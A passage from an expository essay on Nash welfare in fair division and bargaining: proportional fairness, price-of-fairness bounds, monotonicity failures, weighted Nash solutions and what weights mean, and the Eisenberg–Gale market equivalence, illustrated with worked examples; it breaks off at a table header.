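This condition is proportional fairness. When utilities change from $u^*$ to any feasible *v*, the percentage gains never total more than the percentage losses. Conversely, if $u^*$ meets this condition, no feasible *v* has a higher product, because the ratios $v_i/u_i^*$ average at most 1 and their geometric mean cannot exceed that average. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, trace the first use of proportional fairness to telecommunications work in 1991 and the term to Kelly and colleagues in 1998.

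For Ana and Ben, the percentage changes in moving from (7.5, 5) to either (9, 4) or (6, 6) add up to zero. The product still falls in both cases, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Adding percentages makes large moves look slightly better than they are, so a sum of zero does not mean that the outcomes before and after the move are equally good.

Convexity is needed here, as it is in the proof. With indivisible goods, for example, switching from the Nash optimum of (9, 4) to (0, 10) lowers Ana's utility by 100 per cent and raises Ben's by 150 per cent.

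The inequality also implies that the Nash optimum gives each agent at least $1/n$ of the most she could get. Let *v* be the outcome that is best for agent *i*, where she gets $m_i$. The ratios $v_j/u_j^*$ are non-negative and sum to at most *n*, so $m_i/u_i^*$ is at most *n*, and hence $u_i^*$ is at least $m_i/n$. Maximising the sum gives no such guarantee, but Moulin shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same one.

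### Sharing a radio

Moulin's radio example separates the three standards more sharply than the example of Ana and Ben does. Suppose twenty people share the radio, and each likes exactly one of the five stations. A person's utility is the fraction of time her station plays.

To maximise the sum, every minute should go to the station with the most fans, so that station plays all day. To maximise the minimum, all five stations need equal time. The product is highest when the time shares $x_k$ maximise

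$$\sum_k n_k \ln x_k, \qquad \sum_k x_k = 1,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of fans of station *k*. A little extra time for station *k* raises this score at the rate $n_k/x_k$. At the best division these rates are equal, since otherwise shifting time towards the higher one would help. Time shares are therefore proportional to fans.

| Fans of the station | Time under the sum | Time under the product | Time under the minimum |
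|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 0 | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Total utility | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |

The middle column shows what happens if each of the twenty people chooses the station for one twentieth of the day.

In a second version, agents 1 and 2 each like one station that nobody else likes, while agents 3, 4 and 5 each like a different pair of the three remaining stations. Maximising the sum gives no airtime to the stations that agents 1 and 2 like. Maximising the minimum lets everyone hear a station they like 2/7 of the time, by giving 2/7 of the day to each of the stations that only one person likes and 1/7 to each of the others. Maximising the product gives each station one fifth of the day, so agents 1 and 2 hear a station they like 20 per cent of the time and the other three agents 40 per cent. Moulin finds this the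 sensible answer because he thinks agents who are easy to please should get some reward for it.

He thinks the appeal of proportional shares depends on treating the utilities as tastes. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, hardly anybody would choose by a lottery weighted by the number of passengers. The rescuer should go to the fullest boat, which maximizes the sum. If the stations carry news from five home towns and the listeners are all far from home, hearing the news looks more like a need, and equal time seems right.

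### What the product costs in total utility

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced a measure of the cost in a 2011 article, *The Price of Fairness*. The price of a fair rule is the fraction of the largest possible total that the rule gives up. They assumed a convex, closed and bounded feasible set, and for their simplest results they also assumed that every agent has the same highest attainable utility. With *n* agents the loss is then at most

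$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \ \text{ under the product,} \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ under max-min fairness,}$$

where max-min fairness means leximin applied to each agent's fraction of her own maximum.

| Agents | Largest loss, product | Largest loss, max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 25 | 64% | 85% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Losses this large can occur in the radio example. If 10 of 100 people like one station and the other 90 each like a station nobody else likes, playing the popular station all day gives a total of 10. Proportional sharing gives the popular station a tenth of the day and every other station a hundredth, for a total of 1.9, so the loss is 81 per cent. If 50 people like the popular station and the other 50 each like a different one, equal time for all 51 stations gives a total just under 2, compared with a maximum of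 50.

Cao and colleagues found that the bound for the product is exact only when *n* is a perfect square, and derived exact values for every *n*. For two agents the largest loss is 6.7 per cent, which occurs in a variant of the Ana and Ben example. If Ana values good 1 at 10 and good 2 at nothing, and Ben values them at 7.32 and 2.68, maximising the product gives Ana 6.83 and Ben 5. Their total is 11.83, while the highest possible total is 12.68. In the original example the loss is 3.8 per cent for the product and 7.7 per cent for the minimum.

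If the agents' highest attainable utilities differ, the loss can be far worse. Suppose 100 people share a room, each wants a different station, and one of them enjoys hers a million times as much as anyone else enjoys theirs. Both fair rules give each person a hundredth of the day, which loses about 99 per cent of the highest possible total utility. That figure is meaningful only if enjoyment can be compared between people. Cao and colleagues argue that when utilities merely represent each agent's preferences, we may rescale them so that all the maximums are equal, and the milder bounds apply. In kidney allocation, where researchers count quality-adjusted life-years, rescaling would discard real information, and the loss is a number of life-years. Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to the loss in any particular application. In a study of the American heart transplant system that Cao and colleagues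 cite, proportional fairness lost less of the total utility than max-min fairness, as the general bounds would suggest.

Maximizing the product of utilities can lose a larger share of total utility when goods are indivisible. In *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) assume additive utilities, scaled so that each agent values all the goods together at 1. They measure the price of fairness as the highest possible total utility divided by the total under the rule. For the MNW rule, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of agents *n*, whereas for divisible goods it grows only like $\sqrt{n}$.

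In their example with ten agents, agent 1 wants only good 1. Agent 2 values good 1 at 0.99 and good 2 at 0.01, agent 3 values good 2 at 0.99 and good 3 at 0.01, and so on. If agent 1 gets nothing, the other nine can each have their favourite good, and the total utility is about 8.9. The MNW rule gives all ten agents positive utility, so agent 1 must get good 1, agent 2 good 2, and so on. This cuts the utility of agents 2 to 10 from about 0.99 to 0.01 each, and the total falls to 1.09.

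It can't get much worse than that, because the total under the MNW rule is never below 1. Suppose it were. Every agent values all the bundles together at 1, so for each agent there is some bundle that she values more than its owner does. Linking each agent to the owner of such a bundle and following the links eventually leads to a cycle. Giving each bundle in the cycle to the agent who links to its owner replaces some of the utilities with larger ones and leaves the others unchanged, so the original allocation was not an MNW allocation. Since no allocation has a total above *n*, the ratio is never more than *n*.

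For two agents, Bei and colleagues place the worst ratio of the highest possible total utility to the Nash rule's total between 27/23 and 5/4, a loss of 15 to 20 per cent. The lower figure comes from an example with three goods, which agent 1 values at 14, 7 and 0 and agent 2 at 12, 3 and 6. Giving goods 1 and 2 to agent 1 and good 3 to agent 2 yields utilities of (21, 6), and moving good 2 to agent 2 yields (14, 9). Both have a product of 126. If agent 2 values good 2 slightly more, the rule selects (14, 9), whose total is about 23, although a total of 27 is possible. Leximin's worst ratio for two agents is higher, at 3/2.

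Some of this loss is specific to the product. The MNW rule always produces allocations that are envy-free up to one good (EF1), meaning that removing one good from the envied bundle eliminates any envy. Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020) proved in *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* that there is always an EF1 allocation within a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$ of the best total. Anyone who wants EF1 and a high total, but doesn't care about the product itself, can therefore do better in the worst case than with MNW.

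### How far "compromise" is the right word

With two agents, Nash welfare lies between the sum and the minimum in the following sense. If one outcome beats another on both the sum and the minimum, it also beats it on the product. Let *s* be the sum of the two utilities and *m* the smaller one. The product is $m(s-m)$, which rises with *s*, and also with *m* because *m* is at most half of *s*.

This fails with three agents. The outcome (3, 3, 20) has a larger sum than (2, 10, 10), 26 to 22, and a larger minimum, 3 to 2, but a smaller product, 180 to 200. The product gives a different ranking from both standards because it also responds to the middle agent, whose interests can lose out under both the sum and the minimum. Allowing lotteries between the two outcomes doesn't remove the disagreement. The product is then highest at roughly a coin toss, with expected utilities of about (2.5, 6.5,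 15), while the sum and the minimum are still highest at (3, 3, 20) outright. There is a case for maximizing the product here, since the middle agent has a great deal at stake, but "compromise" is a poor description of the result.

*Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the design of a single-item auction as a bargain between the seller and the buyers. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with the buyers counted as one side, always preserves at least half of the greatest possible total. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the seller's expected revenue and every buyer's expected gain, preserves almost none of it in some large markets.

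The problem arises when the highest bidders' values are close. Competition then gives most of the gain to the seller, and an auction can leave more to the buyers only by ignoring some differences between their bids, so the item often goes to a buyer who doesn't value it most. Much also depends on how we count agents, since a hundred buyers contribute a hundred factors to the product and the seller contributes one. Multiplying revenue by the buyers' combined gain instead restores the guarantee of one half. For a class of distributions in which very high values are more common, these solutions all preserve nearly the whole total in large markets.

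Maximizing the product can also leave the worst-off person with much less than maximizing the minimum would. If 99 people like one station and one person likes another, proportional sharing gives that one person 1 per cent of the day, while equal time would give her half. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) bounds such losses in egalitarian welfare under various requirements, including the MNW rule.

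Moulin's three conditions do not distinguish $p = 0$ from nearby values such as 0.1 or −0.1. If utilities have no common unit, scale invariance requires $p = 0$. If they do, the product needs another justification, and it is distinctive within the family in how it weighs one agent's loss against another's gain. When $p$ is above zero, a large enough gain for one agent can outweigh another's loss of everything. At $p = 1/2$, for example, (0, 17) ranks above (4, 4). When $p$ is below zero, no gain to one agent can offset some modest losses to another. At $p = -1$, if one agent has 2 and another has 10, no gain to the second makes up for a fall in the first agent's utility to 1.6. At $p = 0$, a large enough gain can offset any loss that leaves an agent with positive utility, and doubling one agent's utility exactly offsets halving another's, whatever their starting levels.

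That is a tidy property, but people could reasonably reject it, and some researchers leave *p* open. For example, *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) presents learning methods that work for any *p* the user picks. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) call what makes an objective the right one "fairly nebulous". For indivisible goods, guarantees about envy give a more definite argument for the product.

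### When more resources leave someone worse off

One would expect that when there is more to share, nobody loses. Economists call this resource monotonicity, and Moulin gives cases where the product violates it. Jones and Smith use two goods, A and B, in fixed proportions. Each unit of utility takes half a unit of A and one of B for Jones, and one of A and half a unit of B for Smith. With 12 units of each good, the sum, the minimum and the product are all highest at (8, 8). Now 12 more units of B arrive. Good A becomes the only bottleneck, and the feasible utilities are those with

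$$u_1 + 2u_2 \le 24.$$

At (8, 8), Smith can now give up one unit of utility, an eighth of his total, to give Jones two, a quarter of Jones's total. The product is highest at (12, 6), so Smith loses a quarter of his utility because of the windfall. Maximizing the sum would leave him with nothing, at (24, 0). Maximizing the minimum would keep both at 8 and leave the extra B unused.

A better-known example of Moulin's concerns talent. Two agents each divide 20 hours between growing corn and leisure, and an agent's utility is the smaller of her corn and her leisure. If each produces one unit of corn an hour, equal treatment gives both a utility of 10. If agent 1 becomes twice as productive, the feasible utilities satisfy $3u_1 + 2u_2 \le 60$. Maximising the minimum gives both agents 12. Maximising the sum gives (6.7, 20), so agent 1 works harder and consumes less than before she acquired her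 talent, while agent 2 stops working. Maximising the product gives (10, 15), which Moulin calls a milder slavery of the talented because agent 1 is no worse off than before but agent 2 gets the whole benefit of her skill.

When goods are indivisible, adding a good can leave someone worse off under the Nash product, even with additive utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a desk, a lamp and a rug. Ana values the desk and the lamp at 4 each and the rug at 0. Ben values the lamp at 3, the rug at 4 and the desk at 0. The product is highest when Ana gets the desk and the lamp, which gives utilities of (8, 4) and a product of 32. Giving Ben the lamp would yield (4, 7) and a product of 28. Now suppose there is also a mirror, worth 3 to Ana and nothing to Ben. If Ana keeps the lamp, the utilities are (11, 4) and the product is 44. If Ben gets it, they are (7, 7) and the product is 49. The lamp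 therefore goes to Ben, and Ana's utility falls from 8 to 7. If they could share the lamp, the mirror would raise her utility from 6.67 to 8.17.

Maximizing the minimum avoids such reversals whenever it equalizes utilities, since people whose utilities stay equal gain or lose together. Otherwise, reversals can still occur. In Moulin's example, Ann enjoys hitting a tennis ball against a wall, while Bob and Chris enjoy only a game with a partner. With one racquet, leximin gives it to Ann all day. With two, the three possible pairs take turns, so Ann plays only two thirds of the time.

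## What weights do to the product

Without symmetry, Nash's other axioms also allow rules that favour some agents over others. These are the rules that maximise weighted Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities, each raised to the power of that agent's weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, doubling the first agent's utility makes up for cutting the second agent's to a quarter, since $2^{2/3} \times (1/4)^{1/3} = 1$. With equal weights, doubling the first agent's utility makes up only for halving the second's.

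### What stays and what goes

If every weight is positive, maximizing the weighted product still satisfies scale invariance, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, for the same reasons as with equal weights. Unequal weights violate symmetry, however. If two agents can reach any utilities that sum to at most 1, swapping them leaves the problem unchanged, but weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give them utilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

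Proportional shares of this kind arise whenever agents with linear utilities divide a single good. If agent *i* gets utility $a_i x_i$ from the share $x_i$, the logarithm of the score is

$$\sum_i w_i \ln a_i + \sum_i w_i \ln x_i.$$

The division affects only the second sum, which rises at the rate $w_i/x_i$ as agent *i*'s share $x_i$ increases. These rates are equal at the best division, as they were for the radio stations. Each agent's share $x_i$ therefore equals her weight $w_i$, even if one agent values the good a thousand times as much as the others do.

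If the agents would receive something without an agreement, each first takes that amount, and they divide the rest in proportion to their weights. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (Kryskowski and Kryskowski, 2020) uses this formula for patent licences. Suppose a licence creates a profit of 100, and without it the patent holder could earn 10 and the manufacturer 30. A patent holder with a weight of 2/3 gets 10 plus two thirds of the remaining 60, for a total of 50.

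Proportional fairness also carries over. If the feasible set is convex, the argument for equal weights shows that every feasible outcome *v* satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\frac{v_i - u_i^*}{u_i^*} \le 0.$$

An outcome still has the highest score exactly when percentage gains and losses balance, but each gain or loss now counts in proportion to the agent's weight. This condition guarantees agent *i* at least a fraction $w_i$ of the most she could get, compared with $1/n$ under the unweighted rule.

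If Ana and Ben divide their two divisible goods and Ana's weight is *w*, the weighted product is largest when she gets a fraction $5w/3$ of good 1, up to the whole of it. A weight of 0.4 gives the egalitarian outcome, (6, 6). Moving from there to (9, 4) would raise Ana's utility by 50 per cent and cut Ben's by a third, and these changes are equal once weighted, since 0.4 × 50 = 0.6 × 33.3. At a weight of 0.6 Ana gets all of good 1, and she gets some of good 2 only when her weight passes 0.9. Raising her weight from one and a half times Ben's to nine times Ben's therefore doesn't change the division.

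### From the axioms to the weights

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed weighted rules in 1972 and gave axioms for them. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) then characterised the rules that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) states Kalai's result that every such rule maximises the product of the agents' gains, each raised to a positive power, with the powers summing to 1.

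A small change to Nash's proof shows this. Let the feasible set be all nonnegative lists of utilities that sum to at most 1. By Pareto optimality, the rule picks utilities that sum to exactly 1. Call them $w_1, \ldots, w_n$. Now take any other problem, let $u^*$ be the point with the highest product under these weights, and rescale each agent's utilities so that $u^*$ becomes $(w_1, \ldots, w_n)$. By the condition on weighted percentage changes, the utilities at every rescaled feasible point sum to at most 1. The rescaled problem therefore lies inside the first one and contains its chosen point, so by independence the rule picks that point in the rescaled problem too.

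The way a rule divides one good between agents with linear utilities therefore determines what it does in every other problem. The argument requires the rule to give each agent some of that good, because otherwise some weights are zero. Economists do use zero weights. As Anbarci and Sun (2012) point out in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, a firm that posts a take-it-or-leave-it wage has a bargaining weight of one, which leaves the workers with a weight of zero.

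Nakada and Nakamura reach the weights by a route that does not need a convex feasible set. They take the single consistent ranking that independence implies and rewrite it in terms of the logarithms of utilities. Scale invariance now means that adding the same amount to an agent's logarithm in both outcomes never changes which outcome ranks higher, so only the differences between the logarithms matter. A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that such a ranking compares weighted sums: *x* is at least as good as *y* exactly when

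$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(\ln x_i - \ln y_i) \ge 0.$$

The weights determine what percentage gain for one person offsets a given percentage loss for another, and this relationship must be the same at every level of utility. If a certain percentage loss for Ana exactly offsets a certain percentage gain for Ben, then repeating those percentage changes from their new utilities must also leave social welfare unchanged.

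### Two copies against one

Kalai also proved that the weighted rules are precisely the ones that arise from Nash's symmetric rule through replication. Suppose agent 1 has weight 2/3 and agent 2 has weight 1/3. Replace agent 1 by two identical agents who experience the same outcome and so have the same utility, and let all three count equally. Their score is

$$(u_1 \cdot u_1 \cdot u_2)^{1/3} = u_1^{2/3}\,u_2^{1/3},$$

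which is the weighted score for the original two. Vazirani calls the number of copies an agent's clout. Any weights that are fractions work this way, so 0.37 against 0.63 means 37 copies facing 63, and other weights are limits of these.

In Moulin's radio example, a station with eight of the twenty listeners got 40 per cent of the day, the same share that a single listener with a weight of 0.4 would get.

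### Exponents and multipliers

Doubling one person's utility can change which allocation maximises the sum of utilities, but not which one maximises the product, because it doubles the product for every allocation. This property is called scale invariance. If an organiser tries to favour Ana by doubling all the points she assigned to the goods, the Nash optimum stays the same. To give Ana more weight, the organiser has to raise her utility to a larger exponent than the others'.

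Peitler also characterises a weighted version of his relative utilitarian rule, which does use weights as multipliers, summing each agent's normalised utility times her weight. Ana and Ben can each attain at most 10, so for them this is equivalent to a weighted sum of their raw utilities.

| Ana's weight | Outcome with weights as exponents | Outcome with weights as multipliers in a sum |
|---|---|---|
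| 0.2 | (3, 8) | (0, 10) |
| 0.5 | (7.5, 5) | (9, 4) |
| 0.7 | (9, 4) | (9, 4) |
| 0.95 | (9.5, 2) | (10, 0) |

The multiplier rule gives Ben everything until Ana's weight passes 0.4, then jumps to (9, 4), and gives Ana everything once her weight passes 0.8. The exponents change the outcome gradually and never leave anyone with nothing. The contrast is sharper with a single divisible good, where the weighted sum of normalised utilities gives the whole good to the agent with the larger weight, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49.

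We can reproduce a Nash optimum by multiplying each person's utility by a constant, but only if we already know where the optimum is. Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights* starts from Lloyd Shapley's 1969 observation that suitable weights link the Nash solution to the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. For Ana and Ben with equal claims, the multipliers are 2 and 3. At the Nash optimum, (7.5, 5), the multiplied utilities are both 15, and their sum of 30 is the highest possible. The multipliers are proportional to 1/7.5 and 1/5, and a different problem would need different ones.

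### What a weight can stand for

The mathematics is the same whatever a weight means, but the arguments for using one are not.

When weights represent entitlements, such as a partner's two-thirds stake in a firm, the strongest argument for the weighted product is the shares it gives. That partner gets two thirds of a single good and, in any convex problem, at least two thirds of her maximum possible utility. Researchers in fair division usually take entitlements as given, treat them as budgets when goods are divisible, and adjust the definition of envy to account for them.

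Replication supports a different reading, in which the weight is the size of a group with identical tastes. The two readings give different results when a group splits. Suppose two heirs are each entitled to half of an estate of divisible goods. One dies and leaves her claim to two daughters with the same tastes, so each daughter has a weight of 1/4. If the daughters equally divide a bundle that each values at *V*, their part of the product is $(V/2)^{1/4}(V/2)^{1/4}$. This differs from their mother's $V^{1/2}$ only by a constant factor, so the family gets what she would have got. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this clone independence. Weighting by group size would instead give the three heirs equal weights and raise the family's share of a single good from a half to two thirds.

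The reverse problem arises when people who would have counted separately bargain as one. If three people with equal weights share a good and two of them merge into a single agent, their combined share falls from two thirds to a half. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive from axioms a family of rules in which the power of a group with *c* members is proportional to $c^a$, for some constant $a \ge 0$. Four workers who bargain as a group with one employer over a divisible good would get half of it if *a* is 0, two thirds if *a* is 1/2 and four fifths if *a* is 1. If they bargained separately, they would get four fifths between them whatever the value of *a*. Forming a group therefore lowers their share if *a* is below 1 and raises it if *a* is above 1.

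Neither result helps much with groups whose members want different things, because such a group has no single utility to raise to a power. Indivisible goods are also a problem. If the estate is one painting and some cash for the other heir, the mother could have positive utility, but her two daughters could not both have it, since only one can get the painting.

A weight can also be a probability, which was Harsanyi and Selten's own use of it. They studied bargainers who do not know everything about each other and treated each possible type of bargainer as an agent. If a buyer is keen with probability 0.8 and lukewarm with probability 0.2, the score is

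$$U_{\text{keen}}^{\,0.8}\; U_{\text{lukewarm}}^{\,0.2}\; V_{\text{seller}}.$$

The buyer's exponents add up to the seller's, so they give neither side more power. They determine how much the interests of the more likely buyer type count against those of the less likely one. Private information also weakens the guarantee of Pareto optimality. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) considers two players who must award an indivisible dollar to one of them and get 25 cents each if they fail to agree. Each player's risk aversion is private. If these attitudes to risk are independent, the result under Harsanyi and Selten's solution depends on them, which is possible only if negotiations sometimes fail, even when both players would rather toss a coin for the dollar than fail to agree.

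Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the same exponents to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories are the agents, and her confidence in each is its weight. Suppose there are two options, each favoured by one theory, and zero is set at each theory's worse option. The rule then selects a lottery that gives each option a probability equal to her confidence in the theory that favours it. If she also has a third option worth 0.7 under both theories, on a scale where each theory's favourite is worth 1, the rule selects this compromise outright for any confidence between 30 and 70 per cent. Clone independence is an advantage here, because the answer should not depend on whether she counts two versions of one theory separately. The zero is a weakness, because no fact determines what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer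 at least one version of maximising expected moral value.

### The missing numbers

The axioms show that weights exist but don't determine their values. Anbarci and Sun object that the theorems of Harsanyi and Selten and of Kalai merely describe the class of all Pareto optimal rules that leave nobody worse off than disagreement would. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, call the weighted solution "meaningless without a concrete weight-attributing mechanism", because every Pareto optimal outcome can be produced by some choice of weights.

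The complaint holds for a single problem, since the outcome passes through every Pareto optimal division of the two goods as Ana's weight runs from 0 to 1. It goes too far across several problems, because the same weights have to apply to all of them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (6, 6) for Ana and Ben, as a weight of 0.4 for Ana would. No fixed weights can reproduce both that choice and the rule's equal division of a single good, which only a weight of 0.5 gives.

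This suggests measuring the weights. The economist Guofu Tan notes that we can recover them from the outcomes of simple problems, and with one good and linear utilities the observed shares are the weights. But we need to know the utilities. In the tariff negotiation, a cautious candidate country with utility $\sqrt{t}$ settled for a tariff of one third under equal weights. An observer who took its utility to be $t$ would wrongly infer a weight of 1/3. Measured weights also describe how people bargain, which gives an arbitrator no reason to adopt them.

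Anbarci and Sun build the weights into an axiom. It requires each of two agents to do at least as well as if a lottery chose one of them to dictate the outcome, with odds of *w* to $1-w$. Together with independence, this axiom singles out the Nash rule with those weights. The theorem therefore justifies the weights only to someone who already accepts the odds.

Another response is to allow for uncertainty about the weights, as one of Nakada and Nakamura's coarse rules does. If Ana's weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, that rule keeps every Pareto optimal outcome from (6, 6) to (9, 4). Nakada and Nakamura prove that for each of their coarse rules there is one weighted Nash rule that always chooses outcomes the coarse rule keeps.

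### Patience, perception and power

The best-known attempt to explain weights derives them from impatience. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two agents take turns proposing how to divide one good, and delay reduces its value to them. Let agent 1's share be *x* when she proposes and *y* when agent 2 does, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be what a unit in the next round is worth to each of them now. Each proposer offers the other exactly what waiting would be worth, so $1-x = \delta_2(1-y)$ and $y = \delta_1 x$. Hence

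$$x = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

If agent 1 discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and agent 2 at 10 per cent, and offers come a year apart, agent 1 gets 68 per cent when she proposes first and 65 per cent when agent 2 does. As the time between offers shrinks, both figures approach two thirds, which is agent 2's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the bargaining outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks will break down. Anbarci and Sun credit this article with the rapid spread of weighted solutions in economics. They also point out that models of job search commonly give firms and workers unequal weights but assume that both discount the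 future at the same rate, which would make the weights equal.

In other games, weights come from other features of the procedure, such as the probability that an agent makes the next proposal. In Anbarci and Sun's game, agent 1 proposes a division, and agent 2 can answer with a counter-offer and a probability *p* that talks continue. If they do, agent 1 chooses between the counter-offer and a scaled-down version of her own proposal. When her weight is 1/2, the scale is *p*, so agent 2 must accept a 50 per cent risk of breakdown to cut her proposal in half. When her weight is 2/3, the scale is $\sqrt{p}$, and the same cut requires him to accept a 75 per cent risk. This is one way a larger weight could work in practice, but whoever writes the rules chooses the weight.

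Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan look to psychology. Weber's law holds that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it exceeds a fixed fraction *k* of the starting level. They suppose that each bargainer accepts any offer within the fraction *k* of a baseline utility. When these fractions are small, the bargainers converge on the outcome where a barely noticeable loss for one is a barely noticeable gain for the other, and that is the weighted Nash optimum with

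$$w_1 = \frac{k_2}{k_1+k_2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{k_1}{k_1+k_2}.$$

A bargainer who notices changes of 2 per cent has twice the weight of one who notices only changes of 4 per cent. Edgeworth proposed counting just-noticeable improvements equally, which leads to the sum of utilities if each improvement is a fixed amount of utility for everybody, and to a weighted product if it is a fixed percentage. Whether Weber's law holds for utilities is uncertain, since the firmest evidence for it concerns sensations such as heaviness and loudness. Even if it does hold, noticing smaller changes is a poor reason for an arbitrator to give someone more.

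The same difficulty affects weights that reflect force. The economist József Sákovics links them to the parties' relative power in the open conflict that would follow if they failed to agree. Such weights may predict a peace settlement well, but they give a judge no basis for deciding who deserves what.

American patent courts have met the problem in practice. When a firm infringes a patent, a court may set the royalty by imagining the licence the two sides would have negotiated, and experts have often assumed an equal split of the surplus. Judges criticised them for ignoring the facts of the case. Kryskowski and Kryskowski propose to calculate the weight from four ratings between 0 and 1, in which each side assesses its own strength and the other's. If the patent holder's strength rates 0.8 in its own eyes and 0.6 in the manufacturer's, and the manufacturer's strength rates 0.5 and 0.67,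 the patent holder's weight is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(0.8 + 0.6 - 0.5 - 0.67) \approx 0.56.$$

Some ratings can be based on facts, such as the fraction of the patent's life that remains. But Kryskowski and Kryskowski concede that the choice of ratings can be somewhat arbitrary. Under their formula, each side also gains by overstating its own strength and understating the other's.

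## Divisible goods: the same outcome as a market with fixed budgets

When goods are divisible, each agent's weight can be treated as her budget in a market. The agents spend their budgets, in a currency that is worthless outside the division, on shares of the goods at prices that make supply match demand. If utilities are additive, the resulting allocation maximizes weighted Nash welfare.

The economist Irving Fisher described a market of this kind in 1891, and economists still call it a Fisher market. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation such that each agent holds the best bundle she can afford and every good with a positive price sells out. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that a single optimisation problem yields both the allocation and the prices.

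### The Eisenberg–Gale program

Take one unit of each good and weights that sum to 1. The Eisenberg–Gale program is

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \ln u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i = \sum_g x_{ig}\,v_i(g), \quad \sum_{i=1}^n x_{ig} \le 1, \quad x_{ig} \ge 0.$$

The optimisation problem maximises the logarithm of weighted Nash welfare, subject to allocating no more of each good than is available. Prices and budgets follow from the conditions that an optimal allocation must satisfy, and do not appear in the problem itself.

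Giving agent *i* a little more of good *g* raises the score at the rate $w_i v_i(g)/u_i$. At the optimum, everyone who holds some of good *g* must have the same rate, and nobody else can have a higher one, since otherwise moving a little of the good from one agent to another would raise the score. Call this common rate $p_g$. Mathematicians call it the multiplier of the supply constraint, and it measures how fast the best score would rise if there were slightly more of good *g*. So

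$$\frac{w_i\,v_i(g)}{u_i} \le p_g, \quad \text{with equality if } x_{ig} > 0.$$

Now treat $p_g$ as a price. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{v_i(g)}{p_g} \le \frac{u_i}{w_i}, \quad \text{with equality if } x_{ig} > 0.$$

The left side is the value agent *i* gets per unit of money spent on good *g*. It is the same for all the goods she holds and no higher for any other good, so she buys only goods with the best value for money. Computer scientists call these her maximum bang-per-buck goods. To find what she spends, multiply the equality by $p_g x_{ig}$ and add up over the goods:

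$$\sum_g p_g x_{ig} = \frac{w_i}{u_i}\sum_g x_{ig}\,v_i(g) = w_i.$$

Each agent's spending equals her weight, and because every good sells out, the prices sum to 1. Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021), in *Matching Markets*, prove the result this way and note that the steps can be reversed.

No allocation has higher Nash welfare than a market equilibrium. To see why, consider any other allocation, and let $c_i$ be the cost of agent *i*'s new bundle at the equilibrium prices. Her equilibrium bundle already gives her the best value for money, so the new one is worth at most $c_i/w_i$ times as much to her. The weighted sum of the agents' ratios of new to old utility is therefore at most the sum of the $c_i$, which is at most 1, the total price of all the goods. This is the condition of weighted proportional fairness, so the new allocation has no higher Nash welfare.

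The equilibrium utilities and prices are unique, but the allocation may not be. If two agents both buy the same two goods, they can trade some of one for some of the other at the equilibrium prices without changing either agent's utility.

### Ana and Ben go shopping

Let Ana and Ben have budgets of 1/2 each. At the Nash optimum, (7.5, 5), the rate for good 1 is 0.5 × 9/7.5 = 0.6 for Ana and 0.5 × 6/5 = 0.6 for Ben, so good 1 costs 0.6. Only Ben holds good 2, so his rate sets its price at 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4. At these prices Ana gets a value of 15 per unit of money from good 1 and only 2.5 from good 2, so she spends her whole budget on good 1 and gets 0.5/0.6 = 5/6 of it. Ben gets 10 per unit of money from either good. He buys all of good 2 for 0.4 and spends his remaining 0.1 on the last sixth of good 1.

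When Ana's budget is *w* and Ben's is $1-w$, there are three cases. If $w < 0.6$, Ben buys some of both goods, so the prices must make him indifferent between them. Those prices are 0.6 and 0.4, and Ana buys $5w/3$ of good 1. At $w = 0.6$ she can afford all of it. From there up to 0.9, Ana buys all of good 1 and Ben buys all of good 2, so the prices equal their budgets. Above 0.9, Ana has enough money that good 2 becomes worth buying too. The prices stay at 0.9 and 0.1, which make her indifferent, and after paying for good 1 she buys a fraction $(w-0.9)/0.1 = 10w-9$ of good 2.

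| Ana's budget | Prices of goods 1 and 2 | Ana buys | Utilities (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
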